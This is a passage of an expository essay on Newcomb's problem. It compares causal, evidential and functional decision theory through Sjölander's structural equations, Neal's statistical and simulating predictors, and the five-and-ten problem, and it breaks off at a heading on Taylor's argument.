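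This simplifies to α² = (1 − α)², which holds only when α = 1/2. So if the predictor does better than chance, she cannot choose at random independently of his forecast. Since the proof works for any α above 1/2, Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, a claim they repeated in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013). They conclude that the English statement of the problem doesn't specify which game the agent is playing, and that the question has a single correct answer once somebody specifies the game.

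This is close to the anonymous commenter's view that a precise statement would leave nothing to argue about. The proof is correct, but Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. The arithmetic supports him, because in Realist's game the predictor's accuracy about two-boxers is the probability that he forecasts two-boxing, and his accuracy about one-boxers is the probability that he forecasts one-boxing. These add up to 1, so the predictor does no better on average than the one who always forecasts two-boxing.

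Two-boxers don't believe they are playing against such a predictor. They accept that the forecast is correlated with the choice and deny only that the choice causes it. Neal points out that these claims are compatible, and quotes Lewis's instruction to calculate the value of an act with unconditional probabilities. Both claims are true in the earlier model of a 99% predictor, because a disposition influences both the act and the forecast.

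Wolpert and Benford's networks contain only the choice and the forecast, so they can't represent a common cause of the two. Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that they need no concept of causality. But the barometer example showed that a joint distribution of two variables doesn't determine what happens when someone sets one of them.

Wolpert and Benford also note that their mathematics doesn't depend on which event comes first. The predictor could make his "forecast" after the agent has chosen, or even by watching her choose. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see him, and Realist would be confident that he can hide. Wolpert and Benford think this version makes the difference between the two sides starker. But if the predictor filled the box after watching, her choice would cause the million to be there, and a CDT agent would take one box. Because the equations are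 the same in either order, they leave out whether her choice can affect what is in the box, which is what two-boxers care about most.

### Structural equations

Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem includes the order of events and, like his model of the smoking lesion, separates the agent's decision theory from her beliefs. It consists of structural equations, each of which states how one variable depends on others. With words in place of most of his letters, they are:

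Factors := f₁(ε₁)

Theory := f₂(Factors, ε₂)

Beliefs := f₃(Factors, Theory, ε₃)

Forecast := f₄(Factors, Theory, ε₄)

Act := f₅(Theory, Beliefs, Factors, ε₅)

Payoff := $1,000 × Act + $1,000,000 × (1 − Forecast)

"Factors" covers everything the predictor uses, such as the agent's age, sex and education, except her decision theory. Act and Forecast are 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. Each ε stands for whatever else influences the variable on the left of its equation, and the εs are independent of each other. The functions f can take any form. The sign ":=" means that influence runs only from right to left, so the equations correspond to the arrows of a causal graph. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and replacing the variable with a constant in the other equations.

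Act doesn't appear in the equation for Forecast, because the predictor has finished before the agent acts. Forecast doesn't appear in the equation for Act, because the agent can't see it. Theory appears in both equations. Sjölander includes it in the equation for Forecast because a predictor may notice things that the agent's theory affects, such as her eye movements, body language or neural activity. His main result depends on how strong this influence is, which the English statement doesn't specify.

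In this model, an EDT or CDT agent bases her calculations on her beliefs, while the equations determine what she receives. Sjölander complains that other writers blur this distinction. He also complains that they call one theory right about Newcomb's problem without saying what it means for a theory to do well, citing Joyce on one side and Levinstein and Soares on the other.

### If everyone followed the same theory

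Sjölander proposes a performance metric, a stated measure for comparing whole theories. He imagines a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, through education or regulation, and who wants the highest average payoff. The metric is the expected payoff if everyone were made to follow a given theory:

E(Payoff | do(Theory = d))

In Newcomb's problem this equals $1,000 times the probability of two-boxing under theory d, plus $1,000,000 times the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Let c be the probability that he forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the same probability if everyone follows EDT. Followers of CDT take both boxes. Followers of EDT take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. The averages are:

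CDT: $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000

EDT: (1 − e) × $1,000,000

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $1,000 − (c − e) × $1,000,000. CDT therefore does better only if c − e, the effect of the theory on the forecast, is less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Two examples fall on either side of this limit:

| Forecasts of two-boxing under CDT and EDT | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
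|---|---|---|
| 50.05% and 50% | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| 51% and 50% | $491,000 | $500,000 |

If the predictor is right about 99% of the people who follow each theory, c − e is 0.98 and the averages are the usual $11,000 and $990,000.

Lewis's condition for one-boxing to have the higher conditional expectation also had a limit of 0.001, but it concerned the correlation between forecasts and how people currently act, whereas Sjölander's limit concerns what would change if people followed a different theory. A predictor can easily satisfy Lewis's condition even if his forecasts wouldn't change when people changed theory. Suppose he asks people only what they studied. He forecasts one-boxing for the half who studied science, 90% of whom take one box, and two-boxing for everyone else, 90% of whom take both. He is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so by these statistics one-boxing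 is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If a policy-maker now converts everyone to EDT, they all take one box, but he still forecasts two-boxing for the half who didn't study science, so they get nothing. The average payoff is $500,000, and it would have been $501,000 under CDT.

This example also shows that Sjölander defines EDT in a peculiar way, because his EDT agents use averages for the whole population. An EDT agent who knew what she had studied, and knew that the predictor used nothing else, would see that her choice gave no further evidence about the box, and would take both boxes. Neal's condition on the agent's knowledge would then fail. The EDT agents in the example do badly partly because they ignore what they studied. Their statistics also describe the population before the policy-maker intervened. After the intervention, nobody takes both boxes, and the predictor is right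 only half the time.

Sjölander doesn't score FDT separately, but he assumes that theories that prescribe the same act to everyone lead to the same forecasts. On that assumption, any theory that has everyone take one box scores the same as EDT, and any theory that has everyone take both scores the same as CDT. An FDT agent would take one box if the forecast depended enough on her algorithm's output, and both boxes if the predictor asked only what she had studied. So she should end up in whichever group does better, as long as she is right about how the forecast depends on her output.

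A theory might also tell people to choose at random. Suppose its followers take both boxes with probability p, and that the predictor then forecasts two-boxing with probability q(p). Their average payoff is:

p × $1,000 + (1 − q(p)) × $1,000,000

Sjölander shows that always taking both boxes is best if q rises by less than 0.001 per unit of p throughout, and that always taking one box is best if q rises faster than that throughout. If q rises more slowly than this over some values of p and faster over others, a mixture can do better than either. For example, if q(p) = p², the best policy is to take both boxes with probability 1 in 2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one. Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to randomise would remove this gain.

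### When the theory matters only through the act

Sjölander's general theorems cover problems like the smoking lesion, where nobody predicts the choice. They assume that followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory tells them to compare, and that a person's theory affects her payoff only through the act she performs.

For the theorems, Sjölander introduces a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT). Under his definitions, a CDT agent asks what would happen on average if everyone performed an act, while a PDT agent asks what would happen to her if she did. Suppose 60% of people would be content if they smoked and miserable if they didn't, and the other 40% the reverse. If contentment counts as 1 and misery as 0, CDT agents all smoke and average 0.6. PDT agents who know their own cases each choose the act that makes them content, and average 1.

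Sjölander proves, assuming only correct beliefs, that all EDT agents choose the same act as each other, and that all CDT agents do too, because the agents in each group compare the same population averages. Under both assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone, including EDT. He also proves that no theory does better than PDT.

These results are less surprising than they may sound, because if each person knows exactly what every act would bring her, and only the act matters, nobody can do better than by choosing the best act for herself. Many causal decision theorists would say that CDT already tells an agent to use what she knows about her own case, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have read it that way. On that reading, his distinction between CDT and PDT disappears.

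Newcomb's problem violates the assumption that only the act matters, because the agent's theory also influences the forecast, which determines whether the $1 million is in the box. A PDT agent takes both boxes because doing so gets her $1,000 more whatever the forecast. She does no better than a CDT agent, and if the theory's effect on the forecast exceeds 0.001, she does worse than an EDT agent. If the theory had no effect on the forecast, the assumption would hold and the theorems would apply.

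### A node for the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues place the extra variable closer to the act. In their mechanised causal graphs, each ordinary variable has a companion, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to whatever influences it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which in these problems is the same as her policy. In Newcomb's problem the main arrows are:

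decision rule → act

decision rule → prediction mechanism → forecast

act → payoff ← forecast

The decision rule replaces the disposition in the earlier model, where the node could have stood for a gene or an algorithm. By definition, the rule is whatever determines what the agent does given what she sees, so it can't be a gene or a course of study. It also differs from Sjölander's Theory variable, because two EDT agents with different beliefs follow the same theory but may have different rules.

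We can now use the same graph for all three theories. An EDT agent conditions on the act, a CDT agent intervenes on the act, and an FDT agent intervenes on the rule.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model also has to specify what it means to set each variable. This is obvious for most variables, but not for the decision rule of an agent whose twin has the same source code. Setting her rule might mean changing the physical result of compiling her copy of the code, which leaves her twin's rule unchanged. On this physical reading, the two rules have a common cause. Setting her rule might instead mean changing how that code compiles everywhere, which changes his rule too. On this logical reading, an arrow runs from her rule to his. People who agree on every node can therefore draw different arrows if they disagree about what setting her rule means.

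The physical interventions have the advantage that researchers could, in principle, learn their results by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe the data that several theories need. For EDT, an experimenter would only need to watch similar agents play and record their choices and winnings. For CDT, she would have to assign acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, she would assign decision rules before the forecast. To estimate Sjölander's metric, she could teach randomly chosen people EDT or CDT before the forecast.

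If a 99% accurate predictor adapts to the assigned rules, one-boxers would average $979,000 more than two-boxers when we observe people's choices or assign rules before the forecast. If we assign acts after the forecast, two-boxers would average $1,000 more. Neither side has reason to dispute these figures, but they disagree about which experiment resembles an agent deciding what to do.

### Moving the decision upstream without logic

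Some philosophers argue for one-boxing without using FDT's logical counterfactuals. They place the agent's choice before the prediction, so the choice can be an ordinary cause of the million being in the box.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. According to Neal, Spohn thinks the agent has in effect decided before the forecast, even if she has never considered the question, because deliberating only reveals a view she already held. If so, her decision influences both the forecast and her act. Neal objects that this contradicts common sense, since people reconsider their views and reach quite different conclusions.

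The objection is strongest against a predictor who knows little about how the agent thinks. If people often changed their minds in front of the boxes, a predictor who saw only their earlier opinions would often be wrong. A predictor who is almost always right must also foresee these changes, so something that leads to them must already be present when he makes the forecast. It need not be a decision, because a person's character and memories may lead her to a conclusion she has not yet reached.

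Christopher Meacham's 2010 proposal doesn't require the agent to have decided already, so she may have only just begun to think about the problem. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, she picks the policy that is best overall, and so acts as she would ideally have bound herself to act. She takes one box because a policy of one-boxing would have led the predictor to fill that box. But she then needs a reason to keep a commitment she never made, whereas on Spohn's view she is carrying out her own decision.

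The proposals may also lead to different choices when the agent can see into both boxes. Meacham's agent still follows the best policy and leaves the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's theory and updateful FDT, whose agent conditions on the full box and takes both. If the similarity extends to this case, Spohn's agent also takes both. An updateless CDT agent, which chooses a policy by its ordinary effects, still defects in the twin dilemma.

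### Promoting a theory and choosing an act

A causal decision theorist can accept Sjölander's calculation and still take both boxes, because the policy-maker decides which theory people will follow before the predictor examines them, while the agent chooses boxes after the predictor has finished. Causal decision theorists already draw this distinction between cultivating a disposition and performing an act.

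Sjölander's metric doesn't conflict with this reply. The policy-maker calculates it by intervening on people's theories and working out the effects, as CDT requires. If she follows CDT and the effect on the forecast is greater than 0.001, she will promote EDT. If she later plays the game, she will take both boxes unless she has also converted herself to EDT.

The timing of the lessons also matters. If she can reach people only after the forecast and before they choose, the lessons can't alter the forecast, so c − e is zero. She then does best to teach CDT, which earns each of them an extra $1,000. The metric favours a one-boxing theory only when people learn it early enough to affect the forecast. Someone standing in front of the boxes is past that point, so a two-boxer can cite the same metric to support taking both boxes.

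Sjölander gives the two-boxer another argument when he explains why his theorems need the assumption that only the act matters. He imagines that following CDT makes people too introspective and so less happy, even though the acts it recommends are better for them. A policy-maker would have a good reason not to teach them CDT, but their unhappiness would not make those acts irrational. The two-boxer can say that the missing million is like this unhappiness, since both are effects of following her theory that don't come about through her act.

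The comparison is not exact, because the unhappiness depends on how people think, whereas Sjölander assumes that the forecast depends only on which act a theory prescribes. Any theory that prescribed one-boxing would then get the million just as often, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they call Newcomb's problem fair. The two-boxer can answer that the forecast depended on what her theory prescribed when the predictor examined her, and that nothing she does now will change it. An FDT agent denies that her present deliberation is separate from what the predictor examined, because she regards both as instances of one computation. That may be true if the predictor worked through her reasoning in advance, but it is false if he only asked what she had studied.

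## Two ways to build the predictor, by statistics or by simulation

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks 57 years of debate have failed to settle Newcomb's problem because philosophers rarely describe it concretely enough to show which kind of predictor they mean. He describes two kinds. The first asks people what they studied and predicts their choices from statistics about groups, and Neal argues that a participant should take both boxes. The second simulates the participant's thoughts, and he argues that she should take only one. He thinks CDT gives the right advice in both cases.

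### What counts as a genuine Newcomb problem

Neal lists thirteen conditions, most of which other writers take for granted. The participants are human beings, and some take one box while others take both. The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. He examines each participant without changing how she thinks, then fills the boxes and can't change their contents afterwards. She then goes into a room to deliberate, with as much time as she needs and the freedom to change her mind. She knows the rules and how accurate the predictor is. She cares only about the money she will get this time, and she will never play again.

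She needs the time because any thinking she did before the forecast could have influenced it. Neal dismisses a proposal to predict choices from brain activity that appears 350 to 400 milliseconds before people become aware of deciding, since it would leave less than half a second between the forecast and the choice. He also requires that some participants be less than perfectly rational, because perfectly rational people would all choose the same thing and anyone could predict them.

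The most important condition is that the predictor must be equally reliable about the participant whatever she knows about herself. Neal shows how easily a writer can break this condition, using a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which an oracle on a game show is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle asked her only about that. Her classmates scoff at anyone who takes one box. She takes both, finds the opaque box empty, and looks foolish. But she could have worked out that it was empty before she chose, so her choice gave her no further evidence about it, and an EDT agent in her place would also have taken both.

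Neal offers his statistical predictor as an answer to a challenge from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Bermúdez asked people who use Newcomb's problem against existing theories to describe a case fully, and to explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires.

### A predictor who uses statistics

This predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, or have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Those four facts give 16 categories. A fact can be useful even if it has little influence on the choice. Height, for example, is evidence of sex, which might affect the choice.

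The predictor also has to find out how often people in each category take one box. He can't rely on asking them, because what people say they would do often differs from what they do with real money. Neal's predictor therefore deceives a sample of people. He tells them that they are facing a predictor with accuracy R, perhaps bribes others to pose as satisfied past participants, and records the sample's choices. If he can't reach R using these records, he announces a lower figure to new people, and repeats this until he can achieve the accuracy he announces.

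In one of Neal's examples there are two categories. People in the first seldom take one box, and people in the second do so slightly more often than not. If the predictor forecast the majority choice in each category, he would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, he always forecasts one-boxing in the second category, and does so at random 13.9% of the time in the first. He is then right about 77% of each group. With the usual amounts in the boxes, the average winnings are roughly:

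| | Share of people | Share who take one box | Opaque box full | One-boxers win | Two-boxers win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

A participant who doesn't know her category, or anything else that bears on it, should be 77% confident that the forecast is right whichever choice she makes. EDT therefore recommends one box, while CDT recommends both. The table shows why each side finds its answer obvious. One-boxers are far richer overall, but two-boxers are $1,000 ahead within each category, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Most one-boxers are rich because they belong to the second category, and taking one box doesn't move anyone into it.

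A little evidence suggests that such predictions are feasible. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the same session, and had been right about most people so far. Of these participants, 65% took one box, though the prize was worth only about a dollar. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. Even so, EDT and CDT already conflict at 50.05% accuracy.

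The condition about self-knowledge is harder to satisfy. A participant who knows her category and how the predictor treats it is in the same position as the philosophy student. Neal's predictor can avoid this by using brain volume or gene variants, which few people know about themselves, or by keeping his categories secret. The condition can also hold if she knows her category but has no idea how people in it tend to choose. Her own choice is then evidence about how they choose, and so about the forecast. If there are two categories of equal size and she has the same expectations about both, a predictor with an overall accuracy of 70% is also 70% accurate from her point of view. Neal calculates that if the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, the figure becomes about 72% for someone in the larger and 63% for someone in the smaller.

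More lopsided expectations can make a participant's confidence in the forecast depend on what she chooses. In Neal's most extreme example, a participant in the smaller category should be 77% confident that the forecast is right if she takes one box, but only 29% confident if she takes both. This badly violates his condition, but the theories still conflict. The average of the two figures is above 50.05%, so EDT still recommends one box, by $769,000 to $714,000. The condition is therefore stricter than it needs to be just to make the theories disagree.

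Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to his scenario. Someone who has just thought of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor who knows only her category could have foreseen it. Neal admits that whether anyone could run the experiment successfully is an empirical question. He claims only that success is easy to imagine without adding anything fantastic, which is enough to answer Bermúdez.

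### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal imagines a predictor who is right 80% of the time in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, two groups that differ in religion, diet, relatives and reading. A participant doesn't know whether the predictor uses church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, or which of the many differences between the groups influences how people choose. Neal argues that if she learned exactly how her choice and the forecast were connected, she would take both boxes, just as someone who knew whether she had the lesion would smoke. Since this is true of every possible connection, she should take both boxes even without knowing the actual connection. He suspects that people are drawn to one-boxing because a realistic case contains too many possible connections to picture.

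He reports a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a single gene, and a participant who took a genetic test would take both boxes whatever the result. Arif Ahmed objects that the test changes the problem, because afterwards her choice is no longer a symptom of what is in the box. Anyone who assumes that this makes no difference to what she should do is already assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed is right that the argument doesn't compel an evidentialist to take both boxes. Neal has described everything relevant about this predictor, and the two theories still disagree.

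He hopes to change readers' minds with a simpler case, the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. If most of them would take one box, he fills everyone's opaque box, and if most would take both, he leaves everyone's empty. A participant knows only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first considers these equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, her own choice is evidence about which it is:

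P(full | she takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The box is likewise 80% likely to be empty if she takes both. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, while CDT recommends taking both boxes as usual. But all the participants in Toronto find the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual argument that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply.

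The example works only because it compares people within one city. Suppose there are many cities of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Across all of them, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, so the argument from results is as strong as before. Neal discusses a similar arrangement of groups in the prisoner's dilemma, and replies that people don't control which group they belong to. Wells said much the same about unequal opportunities, so an evidentialist who wasn't persuaded by Wells won't be persuaded by the Toronto example either.

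### Embezzlers and voters

Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma is closer to the impersonal problem than to the standard one, because it contains no individual forecast. In his version, the embezzlers Alice and Sue can each send $1 million to the other or $1,000 to herself. Sue's choice is no better a guide to what Alice will do than to what any other embezzler like them would do. If Alice cooperates, she learns only that such people are somewhat more likely to cooperate than she had thought. Neal calculates that EDT still recommends cooperating if her evidence about such people amounts to fewer than about 1,000 observed cases, split evenly between cooperation and defection. He thinks she should defect. If members of one population pair off at random, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors.

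He stipulates that Alice and Sue each know little about how the other reasons. That makes the case weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, in which each player knows that the other thinks as she does, so his conclusion doesn't carry over to exact copies.

A referendum with many voters is even closer to the impersonal problem. Suppose it passes only if more than half of those eligible vote yes, and a selfish supporter has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote. EDT may recommend voting, because her vote is a sign that other supporters will turn out, while CDT recommends staying at home. Neal then gives an example that is awkward for EDT. A voter is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate, but she thinks her decision whether to vote is evidence only of what other conscientious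 people will do, and most of them support his opponent. EDT therefore advises her not to vote, because her voting would be evidence that they will vote too.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite as an advantage of FDT that its followers form successful voting coalitions. An FDT agent would consider only the voters whose decisions depend on the same function as hers. She would also worry about conscientious conservatives if their decisions depended on that function, but sharing a personality trait with her would not be enough to include them.

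### When the participant may be the simulation

Neal doubts that a statistical predictor of human choices could ever be 99.99% accurate. A person's choice may depend on whether an old memory comes back to her, or whether her pencil breaks mid-calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate both her deliberation and the room around her. Nobody can do this today, and quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy, but Neal thinks a close one is probably possible in principle.

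He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the participant would then be conscious and have thoughts like hers. Someone deliberating can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, so she can't be sure that the boxes have already been filled. If she is simulated, the predictor is waiting for her decision to fill them.

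Suppose that she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and that she wants the real participant to get the money whichever she is. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, taking one box costs her the $1,000. CDT compares:

Expected gain from taking one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Expected loss from taking one box: 0.5 × $1,000 = $500

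One-boxing is better by $499,500, in a calculation that uses only ordinary causes and effects and doesn't include the predictor's accuracy. The difference under EDT is $999,000 × R, nearly twice as much when R is close to 1, because EDT also counts what the other version of her will probably do.

Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had both published the basic idea in the 2000s. It doesn't depend on the exact probability of being the simulation, since CDT recommends taking one box to anyone who thinks that probability is more than 1 in 1,001.

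One could object that a participant who doesn't know whether she is real no longer meets Neal's conditions. He accepts this as a possible reading, and says a genuine Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy would then be impossible. On either reading, he thinks the appeal of taking one box against a near-perfect predictor is not an argument for EDT.

The simulation argument also applies to the transparent-box problem, although Neal doesn't use it there. Suppose that the predictor always shows the simulation a full box. If the participant would take both boxes, the real box will almost always be empty, so if she sees a full one, she should be nearly certain that she is simulated. Under CDT, she should then leave the $1,000. If she would leave the $1,000, she usually sees a full box whether she is real or simulated, so the two are about equally likely, and under CDT she should still leave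 it.

In MacAskill's bomb case, the same reasoning supports two answers, and CDT gives an agent who starts with either one no reason to switch. An agent who would pay $100 to take the empty box should think she is about equally likely to be real or simulated, and she won't risk burning to death to save the real agent $100. An agent who would take the box with the bomb should be almost certain that she is simulated, so she can take it without fear.

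### Three unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and go by the majority. Neal rejects Nozick's rule against random choices as unmotivated, and compares it to punishing participants whose reasoning involves logarithms. He supposes that there are three simulations, and that they and the real participant all randomise independently, each taking one box with probability p. The box is full if at least two of the three simulations take one box:

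P(full) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

Expected winnings = P(full) × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Expected winnings are highest when 6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000, which gives p ≈ 0.99983, so the participant should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. A single simulation that takes both boxes is outvoted, so a very small chance of taking both costs almost nothing, while the real participant sometimes collects the extra $1,000. This policy earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. Sjölander's mixed policies work for the same reason.

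Neal shows that the participant herself would reach the same figure. She has a 1 in 4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3 in 4 chance of being simulated, and her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The two sides balance when

1/4 × $1,000 = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This has the same solution. Two-boxing would look better to her if she planned to take one box more often than in that solution, and one-boxing would look better if less often.

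Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always choose alike. It does, but FDT doesn't need that idea. An FDT agent who can randomise treats p as the output of her algorithm, as in the commenter's model of copies that share a probability of cooperating. All four versions of her use the same p, although their random draws differ, and she also chooses p = 0.99983.

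### What the simulation argument depends on

The argument applies only if an accurate predictor has to simulate the agent, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume. Their predictor might use a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. People often establish the result of a calculation without carrying it out. For example, if one of two long numbers ends in 4, we know their product is even without multiplying them, and FairBot can prove, without running another program, that the program will cooperate.

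Neal has a partial answer. A predictor might learn that someone will take both boxes by reading the articles in which she defends CDT, but she knows about those articles too, so Neal's condition about self-knowledge fails. The predictor would need a shortcut to the result of her deliberation that she doesn't have. Such shortcuts exist for some computer programs. It is an open question whether they exist for people who might be swayed by a stray memory, and Neal's broken pencil example is a good reason to doubt it. If a predictor did have one, he could predict her choice without simulating her, so she could not be a simulation. CDT would again recommend taking both boxes, however accurate he was.

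Consciousness matters for a similar reason. Some philosophers think that a simulation of a person would be a "zombie", which behaves as she does but feels nothing. A participant who knows that she is conscious could then conclude that she is real, and Neal says that he would treat a simulating predictor like the statistical one in that case. But a faithful simulation would reach the same conclusion about itself by the same steps and take both boxes, so the participant would find the opaque box empty even though her reasoning was sound. A program that followed CDT and had no inner evidence of being the original could take into account that it might be a copy, without settling whether either of them was conscious.

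The simulated participant must also care about the real one's money. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she need only value a dollar for the real participant at more than a thousandth of a dollar of her own. But if she doesn't care at all, her choice matters to her only if she is real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate would have no reason to care about her own future self. A selfish participant could answer that she will become her future self, whereas a simulation never becomes the real participant.

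Without this shared concern, the uncertainty that makes a CDT agent take one box doesn't make her cooperate in the twin dilemma. A selfish player who can't tell which twin she is still gains $1,000 for herself by defecting, whichever she is.

### What FDT recommends in each scenario

An FDT agent takes one box against a simulating predictor because the simulation computes the same function as she does. She doesn't need to consider whether she is the simulation, and would take one box even if she were certain that she was real and that the simulation felt nothing.

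Her answer to the statistical predictor is less clear. A mere correlation doesn't create subjunctive dependence, and a forecast from her brain volume looks like a mere correlation. But the predictor's records come from people who faced the same choice, and some of them may have reasoned as she does. Let f be the fraction of the people recorded in her category whose choice was an output of her function. What this fraction implies depends on how the predictor uses his records:

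1. He may forecast one-boxing with a probability equal to the recorded share of one-boxers. Changing her output from two boxes to one then raises the probability of the million by f. This is worth f × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so she takes one box if f is above 0.1%.
2. He may forecast whatever the majority did. Her output then matters only if people who share her function are numerous enough to change the majority. Otherwise she takes both.

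Even f is hard to define, because nobody in the records had exactly her beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these difficulties by assuming that their 99% predictor has built a representation of the agent, which 99% accuracy alone doesn't imply.

An FDT agent agrees with Neal about both of his predictors if hardly anyone in the statistician's records shares her decision function. She takes both boxes against the statistician and one box against the simulator. She and a CDT agent still disagree about a predictor who works out what her algorithm will return without creating a simulated person who she might be. Neal gives no scenario with such a predictor because he doesn't believe anyone could predict human beings so accurately that way.

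## A program that chooses between $5 and $10

All of FDT's recommendations depend on supposing that an algorithm returns something other than what it does return. The five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in "Embedded Agency" (2019), tests whether this makes sense in a case with no predictor. A deterministic program that knows its own source code must take either $5 or $10, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. It should take the $10, but one natural way of writing the program makes it take the $5.

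### How a program can prove that it should take $5

Suppose the program searches for proofs in PA, the axioms that FairBot used, of statements of this form:

If I return 5, I get $x, and if I return 10, I get $y.

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10, so its default is the right answer. Let S be the statement "If I return 5, I get $5, and if I return 10, I get $0."

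1. Suppose PA proves S. The program finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it returns 5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because the program doesn't return 10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever its second part is.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can establish this itself, because it can reason about the program's code.
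4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
5. The program finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything PA has proved here is true. It also proves "If I return 10, I get $10", which follows from the rules of the problem. The two statements about returning 10 don't contradict each other. Together they imply that the program won't return 10, and it doesn't. The mistake is using such statements to compare acts, since a statement about an act that never happens can be true simply because the act never happens.

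One repair has the program first look for a proof that it won't return 10, and return 10 at once if it finds one. If PA proves only truths, no such proof can exist, because finding it would make the program return 10 and so make the proof's conclusion false. A proof of S, combined with the rules of the problem, would give such a proof, so S is no longer provable and the program takes the $10. The repaired program can also take one box against a predictor who runs a copy of its code, because it can prove that it gets the million if it one-boxes.

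The repair works by preventing the program from proving what it will do. Someone who reasons from stronger axioms can still prove that it takes the $10. For that person, "If it took the $5, it would get a million" is still true merely because the "if" part is false. The repair makes the program choose correctly without explaining what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

### Replacing the output by hand

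FDT takes a more direct approach, in which the agent intervenes on its own output. In the five-and-ten problem, the graph has an arrow from the output to the bill taken and another from the bill to the payoff. Setting the output to 10 gives $10, and setting it to 5 gives $5. A proof about what the program actually returns can't change these payoffs, because intervening on the output discards whatever normally determines it.

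We can write the whole problem as a program that calls the agent's program wherever it needs the agent's choice. To evaluate an act, the agent replaces the call with that act and runs the rest. The five-and-ten problem contains one call, so a CDT agent and an FDT agent replace the same call. Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor contains two, one where the predictor makes its forecast and one where the agent takes the boxes. A CDT agent replaces only the second call, while an FDT agent replaces both.

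Replacing both calls is easy as long as they are written in the same way. But a predictor may use a program in another language, or a shortcut that yields the same answer, and then nothing in the text identifies the part to replace. The agent instead needs a graph that shows how other facts would change with its output. *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post that applies the method to Parfit's hitchhiker, first considers how to define the do-operator on a given graph of logical dependence and then, as a separate question, what logical causality is. In its version, being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1, so setting "my algorithm pays" to yes gives 999 and setting it to no gives 0. Both results depend on an arrow, added by hand, from the algorithm to the driver's decision.

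Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for finding the arrows in the graph that their equation requires. They write of this graph that "it is not yet clear how to construct such a thing", and they call the task perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Elsewhere in the same paper they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical".

A problem is technical if people would recognise a solution when they saw one. For questions about causes they usually would, because they can run experiments. Someone who doubts that air pressure moves a barometer's needle can change the pressure and watch the needle. But nobody can change the value of 6288 + 1048 to 3159 and check whether 1048 + 6288 or 6288 + 1049 changes too. Similarly, if two programs always return the same answer, no experiment can show whether the first depends on the second, the second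 on the first, or both on something else. It is therefore unclear what would make one graph of dependencies between mathematical facts right and another wrong, and that looks like a philosophical question.

### Taylor's argument that FDT is undefined

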